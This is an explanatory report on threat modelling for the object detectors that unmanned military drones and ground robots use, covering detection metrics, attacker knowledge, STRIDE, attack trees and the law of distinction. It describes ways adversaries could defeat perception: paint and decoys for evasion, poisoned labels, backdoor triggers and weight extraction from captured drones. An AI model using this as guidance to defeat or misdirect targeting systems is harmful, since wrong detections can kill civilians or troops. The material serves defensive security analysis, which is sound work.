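# Threat modelling for AI perception in unmanned military vehicles

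## How unmanned vehicles perceive, and what a threat model states

Unmanned military vehicles are drones and ground robots. Remote pilots control many of them throughout a mission, and a growing number of the vehicles also carry software that recognises objects and steers by them. Perception is the part of that software that turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. The data come from cameras, infrared imagers, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its main component is usually a detector, a learned model that marks objects in an image or a lidar point cloud and gives each one a class, such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

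"Learned" means that a training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs matched the labels on a large set of example images. No engineer wrote down what a truck looks like. Such a model works well on scenes that resemble the examples, but an enemy can present it with scenes that do not. An enemy can also try to gain access to the examples, the sensors or the vehicle. A threat model is a written statement of what the designers are protecting and from whom, what that attacker wants, knows and can gain access to, and what the designers assume to be safe.

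### One frame through the chain

A small drone whose camera delivers 30 frames a second might film a truck on a road a kilometre away. That distance is realistic. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the range of automatic target recognition in Ukraine had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

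Perception starts at the sensor, where light passes through a lens onto a chip that turns it into a grid of brightness values. Glare, vibration and poor exposure settings degrade the image at this stage, and later steps cannot recover what the chip did not record.

Preprocessing then corrects lens distortion, evens out brightness and scales the frame to the size the detector accepts. Scaling can remove a lot of detail. If the frame is 3,840 pixels wide and the detector takes 640, a truck 60 pixels long shrinks to 10. Some systems avoid this by cutting the frame into tiles, which takes more computing time.

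The detector computes many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Software then removes duplicates and weak candidates, which might leave one box for our truck, with the class "truck" and a confidence score of 0.60.

Tracking links boxes across frames. The tracker predicts where each object should appear next and joins a new box to the old one if it is close enough to that prediction. A simple rule opens a track after three detections in five frames. Suppose the detector finds the truck in 60 per cent of frames and its misses are independent. The chance of at least three detections in five frames is then 68 per cent, and the chance that six such groups in a row (one second of video) all fail to open a track is about one in a thousand. Tracking can therefore compensate for a mediocre detector, as long as its misses are independent. Misses that an attacker causes generally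 are not, because paint that hides the truck in one frame is still there in the next, and the track may never open.

Fusion combines the camera's tracks with those of other sensors. The infrared imager may show a warm engine at the same spot, and radar may measure its speed. This works only if the sensors share a clock and the software has each one's exact position and orientation on the vehicle. The designer must also decide how the system handles disagreement between sensors. If it reports an object only when all sensors detect it, an attacker can cause a missed detection (an object is present and the detector does not report it) by defeating just one. If it reports an object when any sensor detects it, the attacker must defeat all of them to cause a missed detection, but needs to fool only one to cause a false detection (a report of an object that is not there). Under either rule, adding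 a sensor protects against only one of the two attacks.

The chain ends with either a planner, which is software that chooses a path or an action, or a human operator who sees the video with boxes drawn on it. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks on machine learning, describes the same sequence for learned systems in general. One of its examples is a car that reads a stop sign and brakes. According to the survey, an attacker can manipulate how data is collected or processed, corrupt the model, or tamper with its outputs.

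### How engineers score a detector

Suppose a set of test images contains five trucks, and the detector produces six "truck" boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real truck well enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Sorted by confidence, the results look like this:

| Confidence | Real truck? | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
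| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the system reports a detection. In a scene with five trucks, for example, a detector produces six boxes, four of which contain a truck. At a threshold of 0.5 the system reports four boxes, three of them real, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. At 0.25 it reports all six, and recall rises to 0.80 while precision falls to 0.67. The detector misses the fifth truck at any threshold because it produces no box for it.

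Average precision summarises the table in one number. It averages one value for each of the five trucks: the precision at the row where that truck first appears, or zero if it never appears. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes. If "person" scores 0.50, the mAP for the two classes is 0.59. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate these scores, and some also average over stricter overlap rules.

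mAP is the figure that developers usually quote, and it can hide an attack completely. Imagine that a net over the truck in the fourth row lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.45. The order of the rows does not change, so mAP stays at 0.59. But at a threshold of 0.5 the truck has vanished, and recall has dropped from 0.60 to 0.40. A security assessment therefore needs recall and precision at the threshold that the vehicle really uses.

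Papernot and colleagues explain that test accuracy estimates a model's average error on data of the same kind as its training data, so a model can score very well and still fail badly on inputs that rarely occur. An enemy has a strong reason to present the vehicle with those inputs often.

### The parts of a threat model

Security can only be judged against a specified attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes that attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge is what the attacker has or can observe, and capability is what the attacker can alter. An attacker can have one without the other. For example, a supply unit that knows nothing about a drone's detector may still be able to cover its own trucks, while a laboratory may know every parameter of the detector but have no way to alter the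 scene.

A complete statement also lists assets and assumptions. In the drone example above, the assets are correct and timely detections, the detector's parameters and the training images. The attacker is a supply unit that wants to drive past without being reported. It knows that the drone uses a camera and probably a common type of detector. It can change the look of its own vehicles and choose when to move, but it cannot reach the drone or the training data. The designers assume that the software on board is the version they released and that the enemy has no working copy of it. The last assumption should have a date and a named person responsible for it, because a single lost drone can give the enemy a copy.

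The standard vocabulary for capabilities comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current taxonomy is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It lists six for models that classify or predict:

- control over training data
- control over the model's parameters
- control over the data that the finished model receives
- control over source code
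- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs
- "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training samples

Control over the data that the model receives is too broad a category for a vehicle, because it covers a painted roof, a false signal sent into a sensor and an altered frame on an internal cable, which demand very different things of an attacker. Papernot and colleagues distinguished attackers who can write directly to the model's input from those who must work through the pipeline that feeds it. A vehicle's threat model is more useful if it names the point of access: the scene, the sensor, training data and suppliers, the vehicle's interior, or a captured vehicle. It also has to cover ordinary intrusion into computers and networks, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity.

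### Security properties and attack classes

Assets need three kinds of protection, which designers later turn into graded requirements. Confidentiality means that data, models and their weaknesses stay hidden from anyone not entitled to know them. Integrity means that no attacker has altered or steered data, models or outputs. Availability means that perception delivers usable output in time for the mission. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because machine learning research has tended to group stolen model parameters and exposed personal data under that term. The older security term, "confidentiality", fits a military detector better.

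Availability is the property people most often misjudge because, as Papernot and colleagues point out, it makes little sense for a model in isolation. A detector that takes two seconds per frame may be perfectly accurate but useless to a moving vehicle. The properties also overlap. If a detector reports false obstacles and a ground robot halts, the detector's integrity has been breached and the robot is no longer available for the mission.

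Four classes of attack recur in the literature:

| Class | What happens | When | What the attacker must control | Property harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | A changed input makes a finished model's output wrong | In use | What the sensors see or deliver | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Changed training data or labels make the trained model err | In training | Part of the data or labels | Availability if errors are general, integrity if they concern chosen objects |
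| Backdoor | A planted fault makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present | Planted in training, used in the field | Training data, code or the model, and later the trigger | Integrity |
| Model extraction | The attacker rebuilds the model, or a working equivalent, from its answers | In use | Inputs, with a view of the outputs | Confidentiality |

Evasion attacks can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation.

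Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually lowers precision and recall, so routine monitoring can catch it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the test images do not contain the trigger, so the scores look normal.

Model extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a good copy of the model can use it to prepare evasion without time pressure. Grosse and colleagues remark that extraction is pointless when the attacker can get the model itself.

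### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most observe the model's inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box knowledge more broadly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and call everything between the two gray-box. They justify studying white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst-case adversary, and describe black-box attacks as the most practical.

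Black-box attacks can still be effective. Recent methods reportedly need fewer than 1,000 queries in typical cases to fool a classifier. An attacker can also avoid queries through transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on another. A good substitute model is easier to build with training data similar to the target's. Attackers may have access to such data for at least one military product, because the developers of ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module, trained its software on publicly available data, according to The Decoder.

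Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and concluded that all six attacks they examined are relevant in practice, but that published threat models often assume the attacker can alter too large a share of the training data and make too many queries. This conclusion probably holds for military training data, which outsiders seldom reach, but it applies poorly to queries. The survey asked what access companies give to third parties, whereas an enemy who has captured a drone can query it without permission, as many times as the hardware allows.

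### What a battlefield changes

Much of the research on physical attacks concerns civilian cars, whose designers may reasonably question whether anyone will bother to attack them. A military vehicle is certain to have an opponent. Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers act when the benefit exceeds the cost, and for a truck crew targeted by drones, the benefit is survival.

That opponent also routinely captures vehicles. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, an undated Vietnamese report, describes two technical intelligence reports on a damaged Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone with learned guidance, that came from the front line. Ukraine has also recovered Russian V2U drones, in which its analysts found an Nvidia computer with decision-making software, according to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*. Neither account shows that anyone extracted a working detector, but a prudent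 threat model still assumes that the parameters will stay secret only for a limited time.

Unmanned vehicles also lose their links. Russian jamming disrupts satellite navigation, control and video, and the vehicle's own movement can do the same. In *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian news report from Dnes.bg, a former Ukrainian drone operator explains that steep dives sometimes break the Hornet drone's Starlink satellite connection. When a car's perception is uncertain, the car can often pull over or hand control to its driver, but a drone without a link cannot hand control to an operator.

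How often that matters depends on how much vehicles do without an operator. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, September 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield. Typically, a person picks the target and software completes the approach if the link drops. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian agency UNN, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in the critical decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A person on the loop can no longer intervene once the link is lost. According to McAuliffe, one Ukrainian guidance package covers the last 500 metres. At 100 km/h that takes 18 seconds, during which no person can correct a wrong detection.

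Accounts of the most autonomous systems conflict. McAuliffe reports that the V2U selects and engages targets by itself after launch, and that variants from late 2025 carried no communications hardware. CSIS, according to The Decoder, found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and engages targets independently. The CSIS evidence looks older, since the operation and purchases it describes date from 2024 and the V2U appeared in early 2025. McAuliffe's account is therefore the better guide to 2026, though the lack of communications hardware shows only that no operator could intervene and is little evidence of how well the software chooses targets. Such drones are reportedly a small share of the millions that both sides have used. A threat model for a vehicle without communications hardware cannot include an operator who catches perception errors after launch.

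## Describing the system: components, data flows and what must be protected

Threat modelling starts by defining the mission, because an operator's ability to catch a vehicle's errors depends on the mission as well as the hardware. The designers write down what the vehicle must deliver, where and how quickly, who supervises it, and what it does when the radio link fails. A drone that patrols a depot at home needs a different threat model from the same drone over an enemy road, partly because an enemy there is more likely to capture it and take it apart.

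From here on, two invented vehicles serve as examples. They are illustrations and do not describe real products.

The supply vehicle is an unarmed ground robot that carries food, water and batteries along a 6 km forest track from a depot to a forward position. At 10 km/h the trip takes 36 minutes. The camera and the lidar each has its own detector for people, vehicles and obstacles, and the planner stops the vehicle for anything on the track. One operator at the depot supervises four such vehicles by radio. The fallback, a reduced but safe behaviour for when perception cannot be trusted, is to halt and ask the operator for help.

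The scout drone flies for 40 minutes, using a camera and an infrared imager to look for vehicles on roads. When a detection scores at least 0.5 and the tracker confirms it, the drone radios the class, score, position and a small piece of the image to an operator, who decides what to do with the report. The full video stays on board until landing. If the link or the perception fails, the drone flies home along a stored route.

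### Drawing the data flows

The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, with boxes for everything that stores or processes data, arrows for the data that pass between them, and lines for the trust boundaries, where the system should check data before accepting them. Teams can start from a published reference architecture. *A Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Reference Architecture for Attack Surface Analysis* (Maple, Bradbury and colleagues, 2019) describes one for connected cars, and *A Security Reference Model for Autonomous Vehicles in Military Operations* (Rein, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) describes one for military vehicles.

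A diagram that begins at the camera leaves out much of the system, because training settled the detector's behaviour months earlier. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, sort attacks by three stages: data, training and inference (the finished model in use). A military vehicle also needs loading and recovery in its diagram, since models and recordings pass through workshops and laptops at both points. For the scout drone, the flows look like this (weights are the model's learned parameters):

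| Stage | What flows where | Trust boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Images from exercises, earlier flights and public collections enter a data store | Files arrive from outside |
| Labelling | A contractor receives the images and returns boxes and classes | Images leave, labels enter |
| Training | A computer turns images, labels and a publicly available starting model into new weights | The starting model and software libraries come from outside |
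| Loading | A maintenance laptop copies weights, thresholds and software to the drone | The update port |
| Operation | Light and heat reach the sensors, and detections pass through the tracker and radio to the operator | The lenses, and both ends of the radio link |
| Recovery | The laptop copies video and logs from the drone, and selected frames go into the data store | The drone returns from a place where an enemy could have handled it or staged what it filmed |

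The last row completes a loop from the detector's output back to its training data, which an enemy can use to influence that data without access to a computer. Suppose an enemy's paint makes the detector miss a truck, and the contractor saves time by starting from the detector's own boxes when labelling the frame. Unless someone notices the missing truck, the next model is trained on a frame in which that truck counts as background.

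The lenses differ from the other boundaries because cryptography cannot establish whether an attacker has manipulated the light entering them. At the other boundaries, a signature can show who released a file, a key can show which radio sent a message, and a second person can review labels. Cryptography can protect the radio link, the update port and the stored files. *Cybersecurity and cryptographic methods in unmanned systems*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), surveys common attacks on unmanned systems and the cryptography that developers usually use against them.

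The type of sensor fusion also affects the diagram. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes early and mid-level fusion, which combine raw data or intermediate features, from late fusion, which combines each sensor's finished decisions. With early or mid-level fusion, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation before any independent check. Late fusion keeps the decisions separate so that software can compare them, though it may lose some of the benefit of reasoning over all the data together. The supply vehicle uses late fusion, so its diagram has a place for such a check where the camera's list of objects is combined with the lidar's.

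Beyond that point the planner accepts whatever it receives. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so later stages can amplify an error. If a false obstacle gets past the comparison, the supply vehicle brakes for it as it would for a fallen tree.

### Listing the assets

With the diagram on the table, the team can list what it must protect and, just as usefully, where the copies are.

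| Asset | Supply vehicle | Scout drone | Where copies exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor input | Camera frames, lidar point clouds | Camera and infrared frames | Vehicle; recordings in the data store |
| Training data | Forest tracks in all seasons, with people and obstacles | Aerial images of vehicles, some from combat flights | Data store, contractor, backups |
| Labels | Person, vehicle, obstacle | Car, truck, tracked vehicle | Data store, contractor, backups |
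| Model weights | One detector per sensor | One detector per sensor | Training computer, laptop, every vehicle |
| Thresholds | Score at which the vehicle stops | Score at which the drone reports | Laptop, every vehicle |
| Outputs | Obstacles sent to the planner | Reports sent to the operator | Vehicle; operator's terminal |
| Logs | Route, stops, faults | Flight path, detections, full video | Vehicle until recovery, then the data store |
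| Update channel | Cable connection at the depot | Cable connection at the launch site | Laptop, and wherever the signing keys are |

A unit with thirty scout drones has at least 32 copies of the model's weights. Securing the training computer protects only one of them, and thirty are on drones that regularly fly over the enemy.

Thresholds should have their own row because changing a single number can disable the detector. In the worked example with five trucks, the highest score was 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.96 would have stopped the detector from reporting anything, and a check of the weights file would not have revealed the change.

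### STRIDE, and the truck it misses

Engineers have several methods for turning a diagram into a list of threats. The best known is STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose six letters each stand for a type of threat. Some teams apply the letters to every box in the diagram, others to every arrow. Applied to the arrow that carries the scout drone's reports to its operator, the letters give:

- Spoofing: an enemy transmitter poses as the drone and reports trucks that do not exist.
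- Tampering: someone changes the position in a genuine report on its way.
- Repudiation: nobody can establish afterwards which drone, or which software version, sent a report.
- Information disclosure: the enemy listens in and learns what the drone has found.
- Denial of service: jamming keeps the report from arriving.
- Elevation of privilege: a malformed message gives its sender control of the operator's terminal.

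This is useful work, and each item points to a familiar remedy such as authentication, encryption or a protected log. But the link can pass all six checks and still give the operator the wrong information. Suppose an enemy crew paints its truck so that the detector calls it a car. The drone sends a report that is genuine, unaltered, logged, encrypted and on time, and that gives nobody extra rights. If the paint makes the detector miss the truck altogether, there is no message to examine.

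Analysts can try to stretch the STRIDE categories. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) applies STRIDE to self-driving cars and classes printed images that fool the sensors as "tampering with the environment". The label fits poorly, because tampering normally means altering data without the right to do so, and an enemy crew that paints its own truck has that right. Spoofing fits no better, because the usual remedy is to verify an identity, and an enemy truck will not provide one. The category also seems unstable. The paper lists "adversarial visual input" as a separate threat and rates its exploitability at 4, compared with 1 for tampering with the environment, although a printed image could be used for either.

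The team can adapt the method slightly by drawing the scene as an external entity and treating light, heat and radar echoes as data flows that cross a trust boundary. For each object, it then asks whether an attacker could make the detector miss it, misclassify it or falsely detect it where it is absent. It also asks whether the scene could contain so many objects that processing falls behind, which would reduce availability. These questions belong at the start of the analysis for an unmanned aircraft, because its whole purpose may be to observe things the enemy controls.

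### Attack trees

STRIDE proceeds arrow by arrow, so it can miss attacks that combine several steps. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. The goal stands at the top, and beneath it are the ways of achieving it. At some branches any one of the steps below is enough, and at others the attacker needs all of them. A small tree for an enemy supply unit might look like this:

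- Goal: trucks pass before the operator learns of them (any one branch is enough)
  - The trucks escape detection in flight (all needed)
    - They do not register in the camera image
    - They do not register in the infrared image
  - A backdoor hides them (all needed)
    - Someone plants it during training
    - The trucks carry the trigger
  - Someone changes the weights or the threshold before launch
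  - Jamming blocks the reports until the trucks have gone

The painted truck now has an obvious place in the tree. The tree also records the fusion rule. Its first branch is marked "all needed" because this version of the drone reports a truck when either sensor detects it. Since that rule helps only against missed detections, the team needs a second tree for false reports before it chooses a fusion rule.

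Attack trees contain only the attacks that analysts thought of. A checklist such as STRIDE is a good way to search for missing branches. Analysts can also attach costs or likelihoods to the branches, but those numbers are only as reliable as the evidence behind them.

### Working down from the mission

Neither method shows which goals matter most. To decide that, a military team has to start from the mission, as Mancini (2023) proposes in *A pragmatic mission-centric approach to ICT risk and security*. The paper's threat assessment draws on a 2021 threat model for autonomous military vehicles from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where Mancini works, and on a 2023 NATO report, *Securing unmanned and autonomous vehicles for mission assurance* (STO-TR-IST-164).

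The process has five steps, which the team repeats as the system changes:

1. Model the system and the context in which the force will use it.
2. Identify the critical assets.
3. Assess the risk to them.
4. Choose security controls.
5. Check that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Mancini's version differs in how it assigns value. Commanders do not think in terms of weights files, so it starts with three assets they recognise: operative effect (how well the force does its job), classified information and physical assets. Data and components are valued by how much these assets depend on them, and the risks that analysts find in the components are added up to give the risk to each asset. A threat may not affect all three directly. For example, malware that reads secret files on a drone poses no direct risk to physical assets, and a false satellite position can ruin the mission without posing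 a direct risk to classified information.

Mancini's example is a pair of unmanned vessels that search Norwegian sailing routes for mines. Their software compares sonar and camera data with mine signatures, or uses recognition algorithms trained on those signatures. In this example, a fair amount of risk to operative effect is acceptable because the search is routine and not urgent. Very little risk to the signatures is acceptable, because an adversary who knew which mines the vessels recognise could design others that they would miss. Risk to physical assets must also be low, since the vessels work near busy shipping and possibly near underwater infrastructure. Full autonomy is therefore too risky here. One compromise is to let the vessels navigate and collect data by themselves but analyse the data on land. This takes more time and money but keeps the signatures off the vessels.

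The scout drone's detector could likewise run on a computer at the launch site, so that a lost drone would not expose the model's weights. But the drone would then have to transmit video continuously, and jamming would stop detection altogether instead of only delaying reports. This trade of availability for confidentiality might be right for a long border watch but is probably wrong over a heavily jammed front.

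Rein and colleagues, including Mancini, divide the work in a similar way. The first layer of their framework covers risks to the mission, and the second covers the risk assessment of the vehicle itself and a high-level security design adequate for that mission. This order seems right, though the evidence for the method as a whole is limited. Mancini calls the 2023 approach a proof of concept that still lacks finished metrics for the value of high-level assets, and is unsure whether anyone can measure the effect of a security control with reasonable precision.

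### What a civilian model leaves out

Gupta and Passerone provide a recent civilian list of assets to check against, divided into five classes: inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces. To find the weak points, they matched sixteen known points of attack in biometric recognition systems, such as fingerprint readers, to the parts of a car's vision system. They identified three attack surfaces (data, models and inputs) and eight types of attack, ranging from data poisoning to interception of messages between components. They judge the input surface the most exposed in practice, because an attacker with a printed patch or a light source needs no access to the model. This judgement is based on the literature, not a count of real attacks, but it is consistent with the painted truck example.

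They also divide access into three kinds. Physical access lets an attacker manipulate objects near the vehicle or interfere with exposed sensors. Remote access lets an attacker manipulate transmitted data or signals. Privileged access lets an attacker change stored data, models, software or settings. Sensibly, they evaluate each attack by the access it needs rather than assuming one attacker has all three kinds.

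War adds several things to this list, the largest being capture, which none of the three kinds of access describes well. In a poster on driverless vehicles, Bates (2019) said that the destruction of advanced technology after capture needs further research.

Gupta and Passerone treat weather as a condition that can strengthen or mask an attack. This is reasonable for a car, but an enemy can also reduce visibility deliberately, by making smoke whenever it is useful. Wong Paz and colleagues expect people to smash a civilian car's sensors only rarely, and their main advice is to keep the car in a secure environment. Neither the expectation nor the advice applies on the track where the supply vehicle spends 36 minutes per trip.

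Remote access also covers both a laser aimed at a lidar and an altered message on a radio link, and a team would defend against these in entirely different ways. Sorting attacks by point of access keeps them apart and gives five routes:

- The scene. The attacker changes what the sensors look at, with paint, nets, patterns or decoys, and needs no contact with the vehicle.
- The sensors. The attacker sends light, laser pulses or radio signals into a sensor to blind it or to create false data, and has to be within range at the right moment.
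- Training data and suppliers. The attacker alters images, labels, starting models or code, often months before the vehicle moves.
- The vehicle's interior. The attacker reads or changes data on the internal network, through the update channel or on the maintenance laptop.
- A captured vehicle. The attacker has the hardware and as much time as the design stays in use.

A single attack may need more than one route. The backdoor in the tree above requires access to training and later to the scene, so a defender who reliably blocks either one stops it. Capturing a drone mainly gives the enemy knowledge they can use against others. Weights copied from one lost drone can help them choose paint that works against the other twenty-nine.

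## What attackers want, and what a wrong detection costs

An attacker's choice among the five routes depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. In *Understanding Adversarial AI*, published on the Australian defence website The Forge, Arif (2025) writes that states and armed groups could use attacks on machine learning to impede, blind or misdirect military systems. A threat model needs finer categories, because a crew that wants to pass unseen and a crew that wants to draw fire need opposite errors from the same detector.

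Six kinds of error matter here. Missed detection, false detection and misclassification arise in the detector. The other three usually appear later in the processing chain: perception puts an object in the wrong position, the tracker loses an object or confuses it with another, or a correct output arrives too late to be useful.

### From purpose to error

An enemy who wants to hide a force needs the perception system to miss its vehicles, or at least lose track of them, so that the operator doesn't know where they are. Misclassification can work nearly as well. If a scout drone reports an army truck as a car, the operator will probably ignore it.

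An attacker who wants to waste the other side's ammunition or attention needs to cause false detections, or misclassifications that make something cheap look valuable. The attacker gains something even when the operator recognises every decoy, because recognising them takes time.

One convincing false obstacle is enough to stop the supply vehicle, because its planner halts for anything on the track. An attempt to capture the vehicle could begin the same way. If the enemy also jams the radio, the halted vehicle waits for help that the operator cannot give. The scout drone falls back to flying home, so an attack on its perception alone is less likely to lead to its capture.

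Some attackers want the vehicle's owner to harm civilians or friendly troops, which usually requires a misclassification or a wrong position. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones. It also describes the opposite error, in which software labels an explosive device as a rock or an enemy jet as a bird. Arif adds that corrupted data could lead to escalation that neither side intended.

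An enemy can learn what the system recognises by watching how it reacts, without causing an error. Anyone nearby can see whether the supply vehicle stops for an object or drives on, and whether an armed vehicle turns its weapon. The scout drone gives away less because its reports are encrypted, but the enemy can still infer a detection if shells land soon after it passes. An enemy who collects enough of these reactions has a crude form of query access. In Mancini's minehunting example, such knowledge would let an enemy design mines that the vessels miss.

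### The same error on three missions

A third invented vehicle, an armed ground vehicle that watches a road, helps to compare the consequences of wrong detections. Its detector proposes targets, and an operator approves each shot. This approval is a form of human oversight, which US policy on autonomy in weapons is also meant to ensure.

| Error | Supply vehicle | Scout drone | Armed vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
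| Missed detection | Hits a person or an obstacle | A convoy passes unreported | A threat gets through, or nobody notices a civilian beside the target |
| False detection | Halts for nothing and stands exposed | Operator's time, perhaps shells on an empty road | Wasted ammunition, and a shot that reveals the vehicle |
| Misclassification | Treats a person as a fixed obstacle and passes too close | A civilian truck enters the report as a military one, or the reverse | An attack on civilians or friendly troops |
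| Wrong position | Leaves the track, or brakes in the wrong place | Fire lands beside the target | The shot hits whatever stands next to the target |
| Lost track | Forgets a person who stepped behind a tree | The operator counts one truck twice, or loses it | After approval, the aim passes to a different object |
| Late output | Brakes too late | The report gives a place the truck has left | The operator approves a scene that has changed |

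Small errors in position or timing can have serious consequences. If the drone's software misjudges the camera's direction by one degree, a truck a kilometre away appears 17 metres from its true position. A truck driving at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so a report that arrives ten seconds late is wrong by that distance. At 10 km/h, the supply vehicle travels almost 3 metres during each second of delay, which leaves it less room to stop.

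The three vehicles also need different detection thresholds. A false obstacle delays the supply vehicle by a few minutes, while a missed person may be killed, so its designers should accept a fair number of false detections. The harm from a scout drone's error depends on what people do with its report. Neither kind of error is safe for the armed vehicle, since a missed threat and a wrong target can both lead to deaths.

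### The rule of distinction

For the armed vehicle, the third row of the table is also a legal matter. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires that the parties to a conflict "shall at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes it in *Practice Relating to Rule 1*, a collection of treaties and state practice on the principle of distinction. According to the ICRC's casebook, the rule also protects civilian objects, so forces may target only military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

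None of these categories matches a detector's classes. "Truck" describes a shape, and the same model of truck may carry shells or flour. "Person" covers a soldier, a farmer, and a farmer firing a rifle, who loses his protection only while he takes part in the fighting. Even a detector with perfect precision and recall would not settle the legal question, which somebody has to answer from other evidence. The ICRC notes that combatants must also make themselves distinguishable from civilians, but a threat model cannot assume that an enemy will comply.

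Missed detections also matter legally. The ICRC says that even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attacking force must take all feasible precautions to spare them. An operator who relies on the detector to count bystanders will underestimate that harm if it misses half of them. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (IHL), distinguishes civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged not excessive from deaths that follow a misidentified target. An attack on perception can cause the second kind, and it can also distort the bystander count that the commander uses to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

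### Missing an object ten times in a row

The next three calculations are illustrations with invented numbers, though the mistakes they show are common.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.7 in each frame and an object stays in view for ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the object in all ten is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. With a chance that low, a designer could reasonably stop worrying about missed detections.

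Now suppose an enemy paints its trucks so that the paint hides a truck completely from one approach in five and has no effect from the other four. If the drone stays on one approach for all ten frames, its chance of missing the truck in every frame is about 0.2, roughly 34,000 times higher than before.

Testing with painted trucks does not necessarily reveal this. Averaged over all approaches, per-frame recall falls from 0.70 to 0.56, which looks like a moderate loss. A tester who again assumes independence would calculate the chance of missing the truck for a whole pass as 0.44 to the power of 10, or about 3 in 10,000, when the true figure is 1 in 5. The average recall is correct, but the per-frame miss rates can't be multiplied because the misses now occur together. A better measure is the share of complete passes in which the detector never reports the truck.

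It is also a mistake to assume that sensors fail independently. If the camera and the infrared imager each miss 30 per cent of trucks, the share that both miss is 9 per cent only if their misses are unrelated. A cover that blocks both light and heat can raise that share towards 30 per cent or above it.

### Thirty-six false alarms

At 30 frames a second, 20 minutes of video contain 36,000 frames. A detector that reports a false object in 0.1 per cent of frames raises 36 false alarms in that time, about one every 33 seconds. The operator at the depot supervises four supply vehicles and would receive 144, about one every 8 seconds. If checking an alarm takes 15 seconds, the operator would need 36 minutes to check the alarms from those 20 minutes.

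Tracking normally prevents this. Under the rule that opens a track after three detections in five frames, random false detections have about a one in 100 million chance of opening one in any five frames. But an attacker can cause the same false detection repeatedly. If the detector mistakes a planted figure for a person in every frame, the tracker opens a track for it just as it would for a real person.

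If the enemy sets up ten such figures along the 6 km track and the operator needs two minutes to clear each halt, the trip grows from 36 minutes to 56, and the vehicle stops at ten predictable places. Each false detection is a breach of integrity. Together, they make the force miss its delivery schedule and take up much of the operator's day, which is a loss of availability.

An operator facing a stream of false alarms may raise the confidence threshold to stop them, which also lowers recall. An enemy that wants missed detections may therefore get them by first causing false alarms.

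Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, write that prevalent attacks on the availability of learned models result from large-scale violations of the integrity of their output. In their example, an attacker gets a spam filter to block legitimate messages. Each blocked message is one wrong classification, and enough of them make the mail service useless. Papernot and colleagues likewise observe that attacks on integrity and availability often use the same means, and describe false visual inputs that make a self-driving car stop immediately and block a whole motorway.

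The view is right about false alarms and about poisoning that makes a model wrong in general, but it does not cover every availability breakdown. NIST defines these as interference with "timely and reliable access" to a system (Vassilev et al.), and includes energy-latency attacks, which raise the computing time or power a model needs and require only the ability to submit inputs. Under such an attack, every bounding box may be correct but arrive too late. A laser that blinds a camera and a jammer that blocks a report also reduce availability without replacing the true output with one the attacker chose.

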